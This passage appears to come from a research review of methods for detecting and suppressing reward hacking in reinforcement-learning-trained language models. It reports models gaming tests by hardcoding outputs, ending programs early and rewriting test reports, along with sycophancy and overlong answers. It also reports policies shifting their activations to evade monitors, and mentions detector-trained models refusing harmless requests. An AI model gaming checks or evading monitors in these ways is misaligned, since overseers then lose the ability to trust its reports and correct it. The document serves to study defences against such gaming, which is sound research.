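The experiments covered three kinds of gaming: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing too much, and passing visible tests by hardcoding outputs or altering the checks. This table shows the results when the Auditor had trained on one kind or on all three.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
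| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Auditor trained on sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Auditor trained on length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Auditor trained on code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| Auditor trained on all three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy was 36.2% before this training, so the best Auditors removed nearly all the increase. Gaming also spread between domains. A Hacker trained only to game code, with no reward for sycophancy, was still sycophantic 58.7% of the time.

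Detection transferred less well than these results suggest. Beigi and colleagues measure it by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random exploit a higher suspicion score than a random genuine answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 in their own domains and 0.75 to 0.77 when transferred between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between code and either of the others. The Auditor trained on sycophancy still cut code gaming by 13 points.

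An Auditor can apparently reduce gaming even when it detects it poorly. When Beigi and colleagues trained one on random negative examples, its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.82 for their full method. It still reduced sycophancy to 49.2%, length to 238 tokens and code gaming to 39.6%. If the figures without an Auditor are the right baseline, these reductions are between half and two-thirds of those from the full method.

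One possible reason is that multiplying every reward by a number below one shrinks it relative to the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. A control that multiplied all rewards by the same constant would show how much of the improvement came from this.

The Auditor's 13.9-point advantage over a retrained reward model on code gaming is also hard to interpret. Beigi and colleagues attribute it to the Auditor's continuous gating, and argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get round. But the Auditor is also a one-time fix, because they freeze it before training the policy.

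The Auditor's reported error rates look better than its reported AUROC of 0.82. For sycophancy, it missed 8.6% of exploits and wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine answers. It must have scored every exploit it caught as more suspicious than every genuine answer it passed, so its AUROC on that test must be at least 0.914 × 0.932, or 0.85. The 0.82 must therefore come from a different and probably harder test.

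The test with average scores of 0.89 and 0.21 may have been easy. Its genuine answers came from the preference data, the same source as the Auditor's genuine training examples, so the Auditor may partly have learned to tell those answers from anything the Hacker wrote. Beigi and colleagues used the same kinds of prompt for both groups of answers, which rules out differences in topic but not in authorship.

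### Whether the Auditor would hold against a new Hacker

Beigi and colleagues report no test in which a new Hacker trains to evade the finished Auditor. They argue that a frozen Auditor is enough because ordinary training puts milder pressure on it than the Hacker did. One of their experiments partly supports this. When they trained the Hacker on the gated reward R × A^γ instead of its usual objective, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44.

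A yield of 0.44 is still high, and the gated reward also increases when the policy's answers look genuine. If R is 0.9, A is 0.5 and γ is 2, raising A by 0.01 adds about 0.009 to the policy's reward, compared with 0.01 for the Hacker. The KL penalty is also half as strong in the later stage. For borderline answers, then, the policy is under about as much pressure to raise A as the Hacker is.

The later training is a limited test of the Auditor, because the policy could gain reward by fooling it and still gamed much less by outside measures. But that policy started from the same model as the Hacker, so it may well have explored the same exploits.

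Training against an evasive opponent seems to help the detector. When Beigi and colleagues cut the weight on the Hacker's evasion term from 0.5 to 0.1, the resulting Auditor's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and code gaming in the final policy rose from 18.4% to 29.6%. These results don't show that the Auditor can detect tactics its Hacker never found, and its poor transfer to and from code suggests that it often can't.

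### A monitor built before the policy started gaming

Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the second approach in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a coding task whose test runner had three known flaws. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before the tests finished, or rewrite the test report. The prompt described all three flaws and told the model not to exploit them. The original model exploited them in five of 1,995 attempts. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, 970 of an updated version's attempts were flagged for exploiting them.

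To build the monitor, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had another language model write 1,035 worked solutions. About half used one of the exploits, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never mentioned any. They ran the solutions through the original model, before it had learned to game, and recorded its activations so the monitor could learn how the model represents gaming.

The monitor uses a method called Representational Effective Theory (RET). A small network compresses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers, together called a macrostate. During training, the network learns to make each macrostate predictable from the one before and to use the first of the 128 numbers as a gaming score.

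Without retraining, the monitor reached a token-level AUROC of 0.995 on the updated model, so it almost always scored a gaming token above an honest one. This figure excludes passages in which the model merely considers an exploit, which are among the hardest to classify.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu flagged a whole response when at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. This rule flagged all 278 gamed responses and 14 of 275 honest ones. A language-model judge found exploit-related reasoning in ten of those 14, so some of these flags were arguably useful. About half of the test responses were gamed. If only 1% had been, with the same error rates, only about one flag in six would be correct.

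The preparation used some information from the updated model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the response threshold partly by looking at that model's outputs, and the people who designed the instructions for the synthetic text had read some of those outputs. The token-level AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is less affected by this information.

The update also changed the model's activations less than one might expect. Monitors trained on the original model's activations worked about as well as those trained on the updated model's, whether the training text was synthetic or came from the updated model. But the update created no incentive to evade a monitor, so in that respect the 0.995 was measured against a static policy.

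The monitor also only had to recognise the three exploits it had been prepared for. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to adjust the updated model's activations as it wrote. The three exploits disappeared, but some answers with hardcoded outputs remained. One program counted how many times the tests had called it and returned the expected outputs in order.

### Reward shaping and direct penalties

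Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the reinforcement learning from the original model, this time with the frozen monitor influencing training. They compared two ways of using it.

In reward shaping, the monitor changes the rewards. The ordinary reward was a format score between 0 and 1, plus 4 points for passing the tests. With shaping, a flagged response lost those 4 points, and each suspicious token received a penalty of 4. A gamed response that the monitor caught therefore received a lower reward than an honest response that failed the tests.

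A direct penalty adds the monitor's score to the quantity that training minimises, which lets training calculate how to change the policy's weights so that its activations get a lower score. Because the penalty does not change the rewards, an exploit still earns the full reward for passing the tests.

Reward shaping kept gaming near zero in all three repeats, even over 720 steps, twice the original training length. It also produced more solutions that passed the tests honestly than unguided training did. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, worked equally well when used as the monitor, so RET's more elaborate representation can't explain the success. A cruder monitor, based on the difference between average activations for gaming and honest text, flagged so much ordinary writing that its run stopped at step 90 with a reward of zero.

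Direct penalties were less reliable. Penalties based on two versions of the RET monitor held gaming down for about the first 300 steps, but one version then failed in all three repeats and the other failed in one. Penalties based on the two simpler monitors failed in all three repeats.

The earlier replay test showed that by step 720, no monitor used in a direct penalty raised an alarm on known gamed responses. But the main RET monitor still had a token-level AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993. Its scores for gaming had dropped below the alarm threshold but stayed above its scores for honest text. This may be because the penalty stopped once a token's score fell below a cut-off. Lowering the alarm threshold might have made the monitor useful again, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't test this.

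They also note that their check after training used supplied responses, not new ones written by the trained policies. It can therefore show whether a policy's activations have shifted so that familiar text gets a lower score, but not whether the policy has learned a new way to game that the monitor doesn't detect. The training results have a similar gap, because they count only gaming found by fixed rules that search for the three exploits.

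### Why the route of the penalty matters

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain the difference between the two methods mathematically. Let s(y) be the monitor's score for an answer y, and π(y) the probability that the policy writes it. When the monitor reads the policy's own activations, the gradient of the average score, which training follows to lower it, has two parts:

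∇ E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇ s(y)]

The term with log π(y) changes which answers the policy writes, and reward shaping uses only this term. The term with ∇ s(y) changes an answer's score without changing its words. The direct penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used relies only on this second term, so training can hide gaming directly but reduce it only indirectly.

Fel and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the answer. Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated these attempts, with or without the ∇ s(y) term in training. But the probe's accuracy on stored examples, averaged over the two classes, fell from 98% to 57% with the term and only to between 87% and 90% without it.

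This comparison is cleaner than the one between reward shaping and direct penalties, because both versions included the reward penalty. It is good evidence that sending gradients through a monitor damages the monitor. It doesn't explain why gaming returned under direct penalties in the coding task, because gaming stayed low in both versions here. Gaming probably returned in the coding task partly because exploits still earned full reward.

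A policy can also shift its activations without gradients through the monitor. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that reinforcement learning alone could teach this, although it fell short against monitors that combined evidence from all the generated tokens. The probe that Wong and colleagues used lost accuracy in the same way under a plain reward penalty. Avoiding these gradients therefore seems to slow this kind of evasion but doesn't prevent it.

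### Frozen and updated detectors

One way to handle shifts in a policy's activations is to keep retraining the detector. Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested this by training with direct penalties from probes for harmful and dishonest answers. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell much further. Honesty under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

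Responses were less harmful partly because the text was broken or evasive. For example, one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. At the selected checkpoints, clear refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests.

A new probe trained after the process could still recognise harmful answers about as well as before. But when Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training was frozen or updated. A developer who relied on the original probe for monitoring would have needed to replace it.

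They also tried a frozen detector that reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the policy's text, and the detector's score affects only the reward, so the policy can't lower the score by shifting its own activations. This cut harmfulness to 0.01, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for an updated probe with gradients passing through it. The original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85. The policy also refused more harmless requests, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10%. In these experiments, how the detector influenced training mattered more than whether it was up to date.

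With a frozen copy, the policy can still look for text that scores well. In longer runs, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the detector rated as harmless. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor reads a frozen reward model, so it has the same protection and weakness.

Updating a detector can mean two things. Libon and colleagues kept the same labelled examples and relearned how the current policy represents them, which helps when activations shift. Beigi and colleagues added new examples from the Hacker without changing the representation, which helps when the policy finds new kinds of gaming. A monitor that reads the policy's own activations could need both kinds of update, but none of these experiments combined them.

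### Explaining success here and failure elsewhere

Simple reward penalties mostly failed in the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, whereas reward shaping succeeded for Ustaomeroglu and Qu. Neither method sent gradients through the monitor, so that can't be the explanation. The experiments differed in many other ways:

| | Simple probe penalty | RET reward shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the monitor influenced training | 51% | 100% |
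| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Examples used to build the monitor | Unrelated deception | The same three exploits |
| Policy | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Written reasoning for the monitor to read | No | Yes |
| Attempts during training | 102,400 | 46,080 |

Accuracy is the most convincing explanation for the lack of gaming. Let r, f and s again be the monitor's recall, its false positive rate and the policy's honest solve rate. Ignoring the format score and the extra token penalties, the average rewards under RET's shaping rule are

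gaming: 4 × (1 − r)

honest attempt: 4 × s × (1 − f)

If a detector has 100% recall, gaming gets no reward, so an honest attempt can't do worse. With the simple probe's error rates, honest attempts would get more reward than gaming only if the policy solved more than 54% of problems, and it solved about 35% in the runs that failed. The shaping rule would therefore probably have failed with that probe too, unless the token penalties had made up the difference.

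Wong and colleagues' same-task probe suppressed gaming even with a simple penalty. This also suggests that training a detector on the right kind of gaming matters more than the details of the penalty.

Accuracy doesn't explain why the RET monitor kept working, though, because activations still drifted under the same-task probe in runs with new seeds. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's policies went through fewer than half as many attempts, even though training was twice as long, so the shift may not have had time to develop. Their policies also reasoned in writing, often naming the exploit they were about to try, which gave the monitor much more to detect. A larger model may also behave differently.

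The existing experiments can't separate these explanations because the factors behind them vary together. Testing the simple probe with RET's shaping rule, and the RET monitor with the simple penalty, would separate the monitor's effect from the rule's if the task and policy stayed the same. Running the successful set-up for another thousand steps would test whether it succeeded only because the run stopped early.
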